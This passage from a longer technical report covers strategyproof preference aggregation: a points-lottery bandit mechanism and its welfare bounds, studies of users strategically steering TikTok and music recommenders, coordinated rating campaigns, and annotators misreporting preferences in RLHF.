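The points lottery gives them an expected total of 0.655 a round, and a random setting gives 0.667. The mechanism uses each half the time, so it gives about 0.66. Playing either favourite would give 0.6 and always playing mild would give 0.8, so the mechanism closes less than a third of the gap between them. Choosing at random every time would have done slightly better.

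The mechanism can't favour mild much more strongly, because the same rankings also fit the second office, where mild is worth nothing to anyone. If the two people there pull mild second, the mechanism gives them about 0.70 out of a possible 1. Because it has to compromise between the two offices, it does only moderately well in both.

### Why people would pull the arms in their true order

Over a full session, everyone gets the reward from each arm exactly once, so the order they choose affects only how soon each reward arrives. Fickinger and colleagues assume that people care at least slightly less about later rewards, so each person does best by choosing arms in order from most to least favourite.

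The random stops give even perfectly patient people the same incentive, since a later round might not happen. With three arms, the second round happens with probability 0.794. Dana can expect 0.6 + 0.794 × 0.4 = 0.917 from her first two pulls if she starts with cool, but only 0.876 if she starts with mild.

The lottery also rewards the true order. If people never repeat a pick, each of them hands out 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/M points. The total number of points is then fixed, and each point adds the same amount to an arm's chances whatever anyone else does. Suppose Dana gives more points to mild than to cool. If she swaps them, her expected reward rises by

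(difference in reward × difference in points) / total points.

For cool and mild, that comes to (0.2 × 1/2) / (11/3), or about 0.027 in each deployment round. Any order except the true one contains a pair she would gain by swapping, so the true order is best (this is the rearrangement inequality).

Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, describe an equivalent lottery that makes it easier to see why people report honestly. The assistant draws one person at random, then plays one of that person's arms, with higher-ranked arms more likely to be played. Dana's ranking matters only when the assistant draws her, and she then wants her best arm to have the highest chance of being played. This is a lottery over unilateral rules, which Gibbard's 1978 theorem permits.

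### A loophole in the printed version

Algorithm 1, as printed, has a flaw that lets people gain by repeating a pick. Suppose Dana pulls cool, then mild, then cool again, while Emil pulls honestly. Her third pick adds no points, so warm ends up with 1 point instead of 4/3, and the total falls from 11/3 to 10/3. Her expected reward from the lottery rises from 0.327 to 0.36. She loses nothing by skipping warm, because it is worth nothing to her.

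In general, a person improves their lottery by withholding points from any arm worth less to them than the lottery as a whole. They lose that arm's reward once but gain from the better lottery in every deployment round, so with a long deployment phase many people would stop well before the end of their ranking. The claim that the mechanism reveals full rankings is therefore false for the printed version.

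The assistant can easily repair this flaw by offering each person only the arms they haven't pulled yet, which keeps the total number of points fixed and restores the swapping argument. Hiding people's picks from one another also helps, as it did with the earlier thresholds for honesty.

### The welfare guarantee

The welfare ratio measures how badly a rule can do. It is the best possible social welfare divided by the expected welfare under the rule, in the worst case over people's rewards. A ratio of 1 is perfect. Voting theorists call this ratio "distortion", but here that word refers to how people distort their choices. Theorem 9 of the July paper and Proposition 5 of the December paper both state that the mechanism's ratio grows no faster than a fixed multiple of √(M log M).

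The result comes from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, who studied the same lottery for people who submit rankings. Half the time their rule picks a random arm, and half the time it runs the points lottery, with 1/k points for each person's k-th choice. The proof has three steps:

1. An arm has at least as many points as it has welfare. If Dana ranks an arm k-th, then k arms are worth at least that much to her. Her rewards add up to 1, so the arm is worth at most 1/k to her, which is the number of points she gives it.
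2. With N people, the total number of points is at most N(ln M + 1).
3. Take the best arm for the group, and compare its points with a cutoff of N√((ln M + 1)/M). If it has at least that many, the rule picks it with probability at least 1/(2√(M(ln M + 1))). If it has fewer, its welfare is also below the cutoff, and the random half of the rule does well enough by comparison, because a random arm has an average welfare of N/M.

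In both cases, the ratio is at most 2√(M(ln M + 1)).

With fewer than 15 arms, this bound is no better than the one for picking an arm at random, which guarantees a ratio of M because no arm's welfare can exceed N. With 100 arms, the bound is about 47, so in the worst case the group might get just over 2% of the welfare it could have had.

Actual ratios for small problems are much lower than the general bound. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* shows that, for any lottery and any set of rankings, there is a worst case in which each person values their top few arms equally and the rest at nothing. Dana and Emil's rankings therefore leave nine combinations to check. In the worst one, Dana values only cool and Emil values all three arms equally. The mechanism's ratio is then 1.96, compared with the general bound of about 5.0 for three arms. The paper also gives a fast way to find the lottery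 with the lowest ratio for any set of rankings. For Dana and Emil, that lottery plays cool and warm with probability 3/7 each and mild with probability 1/7, and its ratio is 1.75.

The proof also relies on the unit-sum assumption. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where each person's best arm is worth 1 instead, so their totals can differ. The ratio then grows faster, at order M^(2/3)(log M)^(1/3). If people's values share no common scale, no rule based on rankings can improve on order M, which picking an arm at random achieves.

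### How much better a rule could do

Boutilier and colleagues also proved that every rule based on rankings has a ratio of at least order √M. Suppose there are 100 arms and 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100, and each group has a different favourite. Whatever lottery the assistant uses, it plays at least one of the ten favourites no more than a tenth of the time. Now suppose the group that favours that arm values only that arm, while everyone else values all 100 arms equally. The arm's welfare is 100 + 9 = 109, and every other arm's is 9. The assistant's expected welfare is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so the ratio is at least 5.7.

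For about a decade, no known rule quite matched this limit, until Ebadian and colleagues found the Stable Lottery Rule. It first draws a shortlist of √M arms, using a lottery chosen so that, for any given arm, fewer than N/√M people on average prefer that arm to everything on the shortlist. It then plays a random arm, drawn from the shortlist half the time and from the full list the other half. Its ratio is at most 2√M.

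| Arms | Random arm | Points mechanism, at most | Stable Lottery Rule, at most | Any ranking rule, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 15.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 47 | 20 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 639 | 200 | 50 |

With this improvement, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. Bhaskar and colleagues proved that every strategyproof ranking rule has a ratio of at least √(M log M)/8, so a rule with a ratio of order √M can't be strategyproof for every number of arms.

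The proof also explains why the points should be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. For the worst case, it is enough to consider rules that treat all people alike and all arms alike. Any such rule that is strategyproof must be a mixture of two kinds of lottery. The first draws a person and then one of their ranks, with a fixed weight for each rank. The second draws two arms and chooses between them according to how many people prefer each, so it gives any particular arm a chance of at most 2/M. To do well, a rule has to rely on the rank weights in the first lottery.

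For each rank r, Bhaskar and colleagues construct a case in which a small group values only its top r arms and ranks the arm that is best overall at r. Everyone else is indifferent and ranks that arm last. A rule can handle all these cases only if its weights are roughly proportional to 1/r. To beat the bound, the weights would have to add up to more than 1.

Asking people for more than a ranking doesn't help much if honesty has to be best for everyone. *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) shows that strategyproof rules still have a ratio of at least order √M even when they ask people for their exact rewards.

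| What the assistant asks for | If people are honest anyway | If honesty must be best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | √M | √(M log M) |
| Exact rewards | 1 | Between √M and √(M log M) |

Apart from the 1, the entries give the order of growth of the best possible ratio. Using only rankings already raises the ratio to √M, and requiring strategyproofness alone raises it at least that much, but imposing both is hardly worse than imposing either. A designer who has decided to use rankings therefore loses little by also requiring strategyproofness. A designer who can learn exact rewards might do better to relax that requirement, since Bhaskar and Ghosh also found an approximately strategyproof rule with a ratio close to 1.

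### What the group gives up

Half the time, the mechanism plays a random arm regardless of what it has learned. The designer can make this rarer. If it happens one time in ten, the same proof gives a bound only two-thirds higher. The points lottery can also play an arm that everyone ranks below another. The only strategyproof way to rule that out is Gibbard's draw of one person's ballot, but *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* gives that draw a ratio of order M^1.5, which is worse than a random arm's. The best ratio for a rule without chance is worse still, of order M².

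Even complete rankings can be of little use to the assistant, as in the flat. Ada ranks jazz, news, pop; Ben ranks news, pop, jazz; and Cleo ranks pop, jazz, news. Every station gets one first place, one second and one third, so all three have 11/6 points and the lottery is no better than a random choice. Cleo's ranking doesn't show how much more pop matters to her than the other stations.

A worst-case guarantee may also be the wrong goal. Boutilier and colleagues considered people whose rewards are drawn at random from a known distribution that treats all arms alike. The best rule on average then gives each arm points equal to the typical reward at its rank, and plays the arm with the most points. In their tests on simulated and real data, rules of this kind lost very little welfare on average. But these rules don't randomize, so people can manipulate them when there are three or more arms.

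The learning phase is also long, and its rewards are low. With three flatmates and 40 stations, a full session takes 120 evenings, and random stops reduce the average only to about 87. In a full session, each person's own pulls give an average reward of 1/40, no better than picking stations at random.

The assistant must also be able to refuse people a reward. A kitchen speaker could refuse to play jazz for Ada a second time, but an assistant that watches people at work usually cannot withhold rewards. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the best defence of collegial mechanisms, which was that people's ordinary choices have consequences whatever the assistant does. Here the assistant has to control those consequences, and people would soon get rid of an office thermostat that let Dana have her preferred setting only once.

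Asking everyone for a ranking and running the lottery on the answers would be much simpler. This has the same welfare guarantee and is already strategyproof, so the pulls aren't needed for either. The pulls add a personal stake that doesn't shrink as the group grows. In a group of 100 with three arms, if Dana put mild above cool, she would lose only about 0.0005 per deployment round through the lottery, but about 0.04 through her own pulls. With only 0.0005 at stake, someone filling in a form might not bother to get the order right.

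## Recommender users who choose with future recommendations in mind

People have more reason to think about their answers when those answers decide what they themselves get next. Recommender systems such as TikTok's and Spotify's pick videos or songs for each user separately, based mainly on what that user has watched, skipped or liked. The conflict is also milder than in the flat, where one station had to suit three people. Two Spotify users can both get what they want, and both benefit if the app predicts their tastes accurately. Many users still try to influence the app, and researchers have measured this better than any other behaviour in this field.

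### What TikTok users report

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users in the winter of 2022–23. Nearly 60% said they tried to influence their feed. Of all respondents, 21% made sure to watch the kinds of video they wanted more of, and 17% used explicit signals such as likes and follows. A few described distorted choices. One person pressed "like" on animal and comedy videos they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content. Another watched videos in the right category to the end, even if they were dull.

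About 30% of survey respondents also said they would watch different things if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. Nine would watch videos they now avoid because similar ones would fill their feed, nine would explore more, and ten would watch things they don't want anyone to associate with them. The last group may be worried more about embarrassment than about recommendations.

In another part of the survey, people had to choose which video they would watch to get more sport in their feed. Most chose a video about beard-cutting or weight loss. To see less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half explained their choices by what men and women stereotypically watch. They seem to think that the app sorts people into types, and that they can influence it by behaving like the right type.

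The 60% figure is a poor estimate of how many people distort their choices, because it includes people who just watch what they like and know that the app tracks it. The respondents were also workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, mostly aged 30 to 59, which makes them older than typical TikTok users.

### Why users exaggerate their differences

Haupt and colleagues explain this behaviour with a signalling game, in which one player knows something and the other has to infer it from the first player's actions. In their game, the app and the user both want recommendations that the user enjoys, whereas in Kartik's model of lying costs, the sender wanted the receiver to believe something false.

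The app first commits to a rule for turning viewing habits into recommendations. New users then go through a learning phase, or cold start, in which the app shows them a mixture of content because it has no data on them. In the deployment phase, the app picks one kind of content for each user. The app naively assumes that people watch exactly what they enjoy. It also has little information about their tastes, since what they watch depends partly on what it happens to show them.

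An example adapted from the paper has two groups of users and three kinds of clip. The table shows how many of the clips each group enjoys.

| | Football | Comedy | Folk music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football fans | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Folk fans | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Watching a clip is worth 1 to someone who enjoys it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and skipping it is worth 0. During the cold start, the app shows each user one clip on average, though some see none and others see several. All three kinds are equally likely. The recommendations that follow count 1.8 times as much as one clip, which makes the stake weight β about 0.56.

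Suppose that folk fans make up 5% of users. The app plays football to everyone who hasn't watched a folk clip, because about 95% of those people are football fans. A folk fan who watches only the folk clips they enjoy has a 74% chance of ending up with football. If they watch every folk clip, including the one in ten they dislike, the chance falls to 72%. This loses them 0.033 on average during the cold start and gains them 0.039 afterwards, so it is worth doing. Folk fans therefore look keener on folk music than they are. Only folk fans lose out from the app's uncertainty, since every football fan gets football and most folk fans do too.

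If folk fans make up 45% of users, they may also distort their choices by skipping comedy. Suppose they all do. Anyone who watches comedy must then be a football fan, so the app plays them football unless they have also watched a folk clip. Someone who has watched nothing is slightly more likely to be a folk fan, so the app plays them folk music. A folk fan who watched the comedy they like would get an average reward of 0.30 from it. But there is a 19% chance that they would watch comedy and no folk music, and the app would play them football from then on. This risk reduces their expected reward by 0.31, so skipping comedy is slightly better.

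In this second case, folk fans can't escape the bad outcome by acting alone. If they all watched comedy honestly, the app would learn that both groups like it and would recommend it to anyone whose group was unclear. Everyone would then enjoy at least 90% of their recommendations, and nobody would have a reason to distort their choices. But if only one folk fan switches to comedy, the app mistakes them for a football fan. Comedy is like the mild setting on Dana and Emil's thermostat, because it would suit everyone fairly well but people's choices hide this. Football fans suffer too, since the 53% of them who watch nothing during the cold start get folk music.

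Haupt and colleagues prove a general version for populations with two types of user. When people of one type distort their choices, each of them would do at least as well if the others of their type were honest. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, someone will distort their choices if future recommendations matter enough. A longer cold start discourages distortion. With ten clips on average instead of one, β is about 5.6, and a folk fan who watched every folk clip would lose 0.33 and gain only 0.02, because the app would rarely misjudge them anyway.

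This report adapts the original example, which doesn't quite work as printed. Its formula for the size of the minority has a sign error and gives about 57% of users instead of 43%. It also has minority users both skip mainstream content and watch minority content they dislike. Under the app's rule in that example, skipping the mainstream is enough to get minority content, so watching the disliked content would be pointless. The original also counts recommendations twice as much as the cold start, and at that weight the football fans would gain slightly by watching comedy they dislike. Both distortions the paper describes can still occur, but in this example they occur in populations of different sizes.

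### Three changes an app could make

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for an app to act as if minorities were larger than they are. In the case where folk fans make up 5% of users, suppose the app treated them as 12%. It would then play comedy to anyone it was unsure about, and folk fans would stop exaggerating. They would enjoy 90% of their recommendations instead of about 26%, while football fans would enjoy 93% instead of 100%. The average over all users would fall from 96% to 93%, because there are so many more football fans. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy can reduce total welfare. It looks much better to someone who cares most about the worst-off users.

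The second remedy is an automatic private mode. The app would promise to ignore what people do with content that nearly everyone likes, so that folk fans could watch comedy without worrying about how it would affect their recommendations. Users would have to believe the promise, though, and the app would have less evidence about their tastes. Some people who now get folk music might no longer get it.

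An app could also choose more carefully which clips it shows during the cold start. But clips that everyone enjoys, such as comedy, reveal little about who is watching, and the clips that reveal more bore one of the groups. Replacing a clip helps without any drawback only if the new one is both better liked and more informative.

An app that anticipated this behaviour would do at least as well as a naive one, but it would need to know people's true tastes in advance. Haupt and colleagues suggest learning these from explicit signals such as likes, since people can press a button without sitting through a bad video. They argue that an app can take such signals at face value. But because pressing a button takes no effort, it is also the easiest signal to misuse, as their respondent with the animal videos showed.

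### When skipping a good film helps the app

Avoiding content one likes doesn't always make things worse. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a recommender that sorts users into three types: those who click only on horror, those who click only on comedies, and those who click on anything. Suppose it has ten horror films and ten comedies, and Nora likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her clicks on comedies rule out the first type. The app then classifies her as someone who clicks on anything and recommends all twenty films equally often, so she likes half of its recommendations.

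If Nora never clicks on a comedy, the app recommends almost nothing but horror, and she likes 80% of it. The app benefits too, since it earns the same from every click and now gets 0.8 clicks per recommendation instead of 0.5. Nora distorts her choices only to fit the type that suits her best, much like the person in the assistance game who makes one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot.

Nora does much the same thing as the folk fans, but she and the app both benefit. One reason is that her model has only one user. The folk fans got into trouble because each person who avoided comedy changed the app's predictions about everyone else who watched it.

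The drawback for the app is that its data can give wrong predictions about the effects of a change. It has no record of Nora liking any comedy, so its data will predict that she would click less if it showed fewer horror films because some of them are toxic. But the new algorithm would give her different reasons for clicking, and she might switch to comedies and click more. Cen and colleagues prove that an app can predict a loss from a change that would benefit it. The prediction can be badly wrong even if the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the app can describe users very precisely.

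Giving the app a longer list of user types can also backfire. A new type might match Nora's selective clicks better than "clicks on horror" does, but lead to recommendations she likes less. Her selective clicks would then no longer get her a good feed, and she might switch to a strategy that gives the app fewer clicks. A designer who tested the longer list on old data would not predict this.

Looking for behaviour that users don't control doesn't help much either. If an app stops relying on likes and measures how long people pause on a post, users can learn to scroll strategically. The paper instead recommends what it calls trustworthy algorithms, which give users no reason to distort their choices and guarantee them some minimum benefit. It suggests letting people choose between several algorithms and giving them better ways to say what they want. Nora could then ask for a horror feed and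 click on the two comedies whenever they came up.

### An experiment with a music player

It is hard to tell from an app's own data whether people are doing any of this, because the data don't show what they would have chosen under a different algorithm. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues therefore built their own music player. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding 28 with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme results. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

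The experiment had a three-by-two design, with six combinations of instructions. At the start, the researchers told half the listeners that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some listeners that the player would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. They told the rest only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

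The player chose songs at random from a bank of 196, regardless of what the listeners did or had heard, so any consistent difference between the groups had to come from the instructions. The table shows the effects on ratings (likes and dislikes together), skips within the first five seconds of a song, and other clicks such as pausing or jumping ahead.

| Instructions | Ratings | Fast skips | Other clicks |
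|---|---|---|---|
| Likes count more, compared with no information | +2.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Listening time counts more, compared with no information | −3.0 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Personal recommendations to follow, compared with general research | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |

Listeners rated an average of 11.7 songs if they believed that likes counted and 6.4 if they believed that listening time counted. Listeners who expected recommendations also spent about a fifth less time on each song, seemingly to give the player more to learn from.

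Listening times varied more in the listening-time group than among people with no information, as would be expected if the group lingered on songs they liked and cut short the ones they didn't. But the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Strategy or obedience

People in experiments often do what they think the researchers want, and telling them that likes matter is a strong hint. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation. First, listeners who expected recommendations behaved differently even though they had no hint about which buttons to press and didn't know that other people had a different description of the study. Second, the listening-time group gave fewer ratings, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. Third, the effect varied with age. The prospect of recommendations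 led people under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips and older people to make 1.3 more, while ratings increased more among the older people.

The first of these reasons is convincing. The second is weaker, because anyone who concentrates on how long to listen may forget about the buttons. The third adds little, since younger and older people could also have different ideas of how to be helpful, and only the difference in fast skips was statistically significant.

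Learning that likes count affected listeners about as strongly whether or not they expected recommendations. If they used likes to get better recommendations, the effect should have been larger for those who expected them, but the experiment found no clear sign of this. Cen and colleagues suspect that people arrived with habits from other apps and a general belief that likes matter most. Listeners who were simply following the instructions would have behaved the same way, however. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategy than the much larger difference between 11.7 and 6.4 ratings.

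The promise of recommendations added 4.7 ratings among people who used music apps more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the rest, which fits this reading. Regular users presumably care more about good recommendations, though they may also just be faster at using the buttons.

In a survey afterwards, 53% of listeners said they had definitely or probably changed their behaviour between sessions. This share was 23 percentage points higher among people told that likes count than among people given no information, and 16 points higher among those told that listening time counts. Some people given no information also reported a change, perhaps because they were getting used to the player.

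The survey also asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms elsewhere or "hide" things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and the other 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, partly because the question offered examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to agree. The researchers also had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results seem to have varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the main figure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) surveys people on the same subject, along with their "digital twins", AI models meant to answer as those people would, but it also relies on self-reports.

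### More feedback and false feedback

Someone who rates twelve songs instead of six may rate all twelve honestly, and an honest rating isn't a distorted choice, even if the person gives it only to influence the player. The researchers didn't know which songs people enjoyed, so they couldn't tell how many ratings were false. Fast skips are closer to distorted choices, because a listener may skip a song they would have enjoyed. But the next song could be better, so it is hard to say that anyone made a sacrifice.

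The clearest evidence of false feedback comes from the written comments. One listener hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands, writing that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another did the same to push the player towards rock. Outside the experiment, one person clicked "like" on videos they disliked, clicked "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, and left the room with videos playing, so that YouTube would keep offering new things. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, which hides choices from the app without changing them.

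These people were trying to be understood, or at least to avoid being misunderstood. Nobody in the experiment could gain by harming someone else, because each listener expected to influence only their own recommendations. Ada, however, gained by making the speaker in the flat worse for Cleo. The experiment supports the idea that people adapt to what they think a learner notices, as Ada has to. It doesn't test whether they would mislead an assistant that has to choose between their interests and someone else's.

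It also doesn't test whether the effort improves recommendations, because the songs were random throughout. Users of real apps have to guess how the algorithm works. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that users often struggle to get the response they want. One woman searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another couldn't get an app to stop recommending the volleyball anime *Haikyuu!!* after she lost interest in it.

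Li and colleagues use the term "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary actions that people take as deliberate feedback to the app. Of the 34 participants, 20 ignored or swiped past posts for this purpose, 19 started new searches, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. Twenty-one also used the "Not interested" button. Most of this feedback is honest, since people usually skip what they don't want to see. But one interviewee avoided the button for posts that merely bored her, because she feared that if many people pressed it, the posts might not reach other people who needed them.

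### Steering other people's feeds

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. Users therefore affect one another's recommendations, as in the collective assistance bandit, but each still gets a separate feed. In May 2025, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 American users of such platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025). The table shows how many had deliberately tried to influence their recommendations.

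| | Own feed | Other people's feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Interacted with something on purpose | 68 | 20 |
| Avoided interacting on purpose | 62 | 20 |

In all, 32 people had interacted with content, or held back from doing so, to influence what others see. Of the 20 who had interacted, 16 wanted to promote sources that they liked or supported morally. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread. Of the 20 who had held back, eight wanted to keep harmful content from spreading and seven gave political reasons. Holding back can create conflict, because people who want to see a post may disagree that it is harmful. The sample is small, and the paper presents the survey more as a source of examples than as an estimate.

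Fedorova and colleagues then ask when such campaigns work. In their model, the app arranges everyone's ratings in a table and keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose 100 football fans rate football at 1 and folk music at 0, while nine folk fans do the reverse. A pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, so football's is 10 and folk music's is 3. If the app ignores every pattern weaker than 3.5, it loses all information about what the folk fans like.

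Now suppose that 40 of the football fans also rate folk music at 0.5. The second pattern's strength rises to about 3.8, so the app keeps it and recommends folk music to the folk fans. Those 40 football fans still get football, which they rated higher. Their folk ratings are false, but nobody's recommendations get worse, much as Ann's distorted pull sometimes helped her whole group.

If the helpers rate folk music as highly as football, the app may classify them as folk fans. The campaign can also fail if too many people help. If all 100 football fans rate folk music at 0.5, a liking for folk music looks like part of a liking for football, and the strength of the second pattern falls to about 2.7. The app then drops that pattern and recommends football to the folk fans. A campaign therefore needs some coordination, and the paper gives an algorithm for finding a rating that works, provided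 that the participants share enough information.

To try this on more realistic data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model on records from the reading site Goodreads to recommend books. In a simulated campaign, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books added niche titles to their shelves. Recommendations for readers of the niche books improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The campaign also benefits a platform that earns money from engagement, even though real campaigns of this kind are usually protests against the platform.

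*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a real platform. A temporary campaign for a social purpose changed what users engaged with, and the recommender learned from the change and rearranged their feeds. As an unintended result, people kept using the platform more after the campaign ended. These users were responding to the campaign, not trying to train the recommender, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often people distort their choices. But it suggests that a short burst of unusual behaviour can change a real feed for some time, which is what people hope for when they deliberately like the wrong songs.

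## Annotators who misreport in preference-based training

A chatbot company usually trains one model for everyone, whereas a recommender gives each user a separate feed. In preference-based training, annotators compare pairs of a model's outputs, and the company trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. The usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to the annotators' comparisons, and then train the language model to get high scores.

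The possible outputs correspond to the bandit's arms, labelling to its learning phase, and use of the finished model to its deployment phase. Developers can fit one reward to all the labels, or fit a separate reward to each annotator's labels and combine the rewards. Both methods produce a single policy (a rule for choosing outputs), so annotators who disagree are in the same position as the flatmates.

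Ada had to listen to the news to vote for it, but an annotator who picks the worse of two answers gets the same pay and doesn't have to use the answer. The stake weight β is therefore zero, Gibbard's theorems apply directly, and nothing offsets whatever an annotator can gain by lying.

However, comparisons can reveal much more than pulls. If Dana had to choose between mild and warm, she would pick mild, a preference her pulls never showed.

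### A model of annotators with different tastes

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k annotators who want different things from the same model. Each output has known features, such as how detailed or friendly it is. Each annotator has a private weight for every feature, and their reward for an output is the weighted sum of its features. The developers give each annotator a fixed set of pairs of outputs to compare, so annotators can choose only how to label them.

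Annotators don't always pick the output they value more. The probability that they do follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

probability of preferring a to b = e^(reward of a) / (e^(reward of a) + e^(reward of b)).

The probability that an annotator picks the better output depends only on the difference between the two rewards. At a difference of 0, the annotator is equally likely to pick either output. At 1, they pick the better one 73% of the time, and at 3, 95% of the time. Mistakes like these, which become rarer as the difference grows, are the same kind that could reveal Dana's full preferences. The more consistently an annotator picks friendly answers, the more weight on friendliness the developers will infer.

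An honest annotator labels pairs according to their true weights, with some mistakes. An annotator who misreports chooses false weights and labels every pair as a person with those weights would. A training method is strategyproof if no false weights can get an annotator a better policy on average, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting by weights instead of individual labels because otherwise an annotator who corrected their mistakes would count as strategic.

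### A small lie that works

Suppose Fay cares only about detail and Gus only about friendliness, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The developers have enough labels to work out the reported weights exactly, and they choose the output with the highest total reward. The numbers come from an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues.

| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
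| Friendliness | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fay's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Gus's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| **True total** | 1 | 0.75 |
| Fay's reward if her weights were (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total after Fay's false report** | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Fay and Gus both label honestly, the developers choose a. If Fay instead labels as though she disliked friendliness, they choose b. Her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, Gus's falls from 0.5 to 0, and total welfare falls from 1 to 0.75.

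Fay really prefers b to a, so for this pair her lie only exaggerates her preference. If she labeled honestly, she would choose b 56% of the time, and her false weights raise this to 68%. The lie is clearer in pairs she has no opinion about. If two answers differ only by one unit of friendliness, an honest Fay would pick each one half the time, but with her false weights she picks the less friendly one 73% of the time.

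Limiting the size of people's weights wouldn't stop Fay. If the developers rescaled every annotator's weights so that their squares added up to 1, she could report 0.6 for detail and −0.8 for friendliness. The totals would then be 0.4 for a and 0.45 for b.

Gus can exaggerate too. If he doubles his weight on friendliness, output a wins again, until Fay claims to dislike friendliness even more. If both can exaggerate up to the same limit, they end up with opposite weights that cancel out, and the two outputs tie. Breaking the tie at random gives an average total welfare of 0.875, which is better than the 0.75 from Fay's lie alone but less than the 1 they would get if both were honest.

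A method that protects the worst-off annotator can also be manipulated. MaxMin-RLHF picks the output that maximizes the reward of the least satisfied annotator. Suppose Gus now gives detail and friendliness a weight of 0.5 each, so a is worth 0.5 to him and b 0.375. If both annotators are honest, the method picks a. If Fay again claims to dislike friendliness, a seems to be worth nothing to her. This makes her look like the worst-off annotator under a, so the method picks b, which is actually worth 0.75 to her.

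### How one annotator can ruin the result

Fay's lie lowers welfare by a quarter, but a single annotator's lie can lower it far more. Suppose ten annotators care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each. An eleventh, Ivy, cares only about rhyme, also with a weight of 1, and nobody cares about emoji.

| | Accuracy | Rhyme | Emoji | True total | Total after Ivy's false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
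| Plain answer | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Rhyming answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Ivy reports a weight of 10 on emoji and 0 on everything else. The rhyming answer now wins, so she gains 0.1 while the others lose 9.8 in total. Exaggerating her love of rhyme wouldn't have worked, because even a weight of 10 would have added only 1 to the total. Emoji work because the rhyming answer is full of them and no honest annotator's weight on emoji offsets hers.

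Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this kind of lie can eliminate almost all of the group's welfare (Proposition 3.4). They define welfare as an average but calculate this loss as a total, so the average loss is smaller by a factor of k, though the share of welfare lost is the same.

The proof depends more on the assumption that Ivy can claim as much weight as everyone else combined than on its use of a feature nobody cares about. She could also have got her way without mentioning emoji, by reporting weights of −9.9 on accuracy and 1.4 on rhyme. The rescaling that failed to stop Fay would stop Ivy, because the plain answer's total would always be at least 8.8 and the rhyming answer's would always be below 1. But rescaling also removes honest differences in how much people care, which is the drawback of the unit-sum assumption.

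To claim a large weight, Ivy only has to pick the answer with more emoji every time. The others, with a weight of 1, would choose a fully accurate answer over a fully inaccurate one only 73% of the time. An honest annotator who is unusually careful would also gain influence this way, because strong preferences and careful choices have the same effect in the Bradley–Terry model.

### What a strategyproof method can guarantee

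Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare (Corollary 3.6). In the proof, they give each output its own feature, so annotators can rank the outputs in any order. Labelling then amounts to voting, and by Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must either follow one annotator's ranking or choose between only two outputs.

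Suppose the method follows the reports of only one of ten annotators. That person's favourite output is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. Their second choice is worth almost 1 to them and 1 to each of the others. The method picks the favourite, for a total value of 1, when the second choice would have given almost 10. The average annotator loses about 0.9, in line with the general bound of (k − 1)/k in Theorem 3.5. A method limited to two outputs can do even worse, since everyone might dislike both. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the bound holds even if the developers know everyone's reported weights exactly.

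A guarantee of 1/k is very weak. If everyone's favourite is worth 1 to them and no output has a negative value for anyone, a company could get the same guarantee by letting one annotator decide alone.

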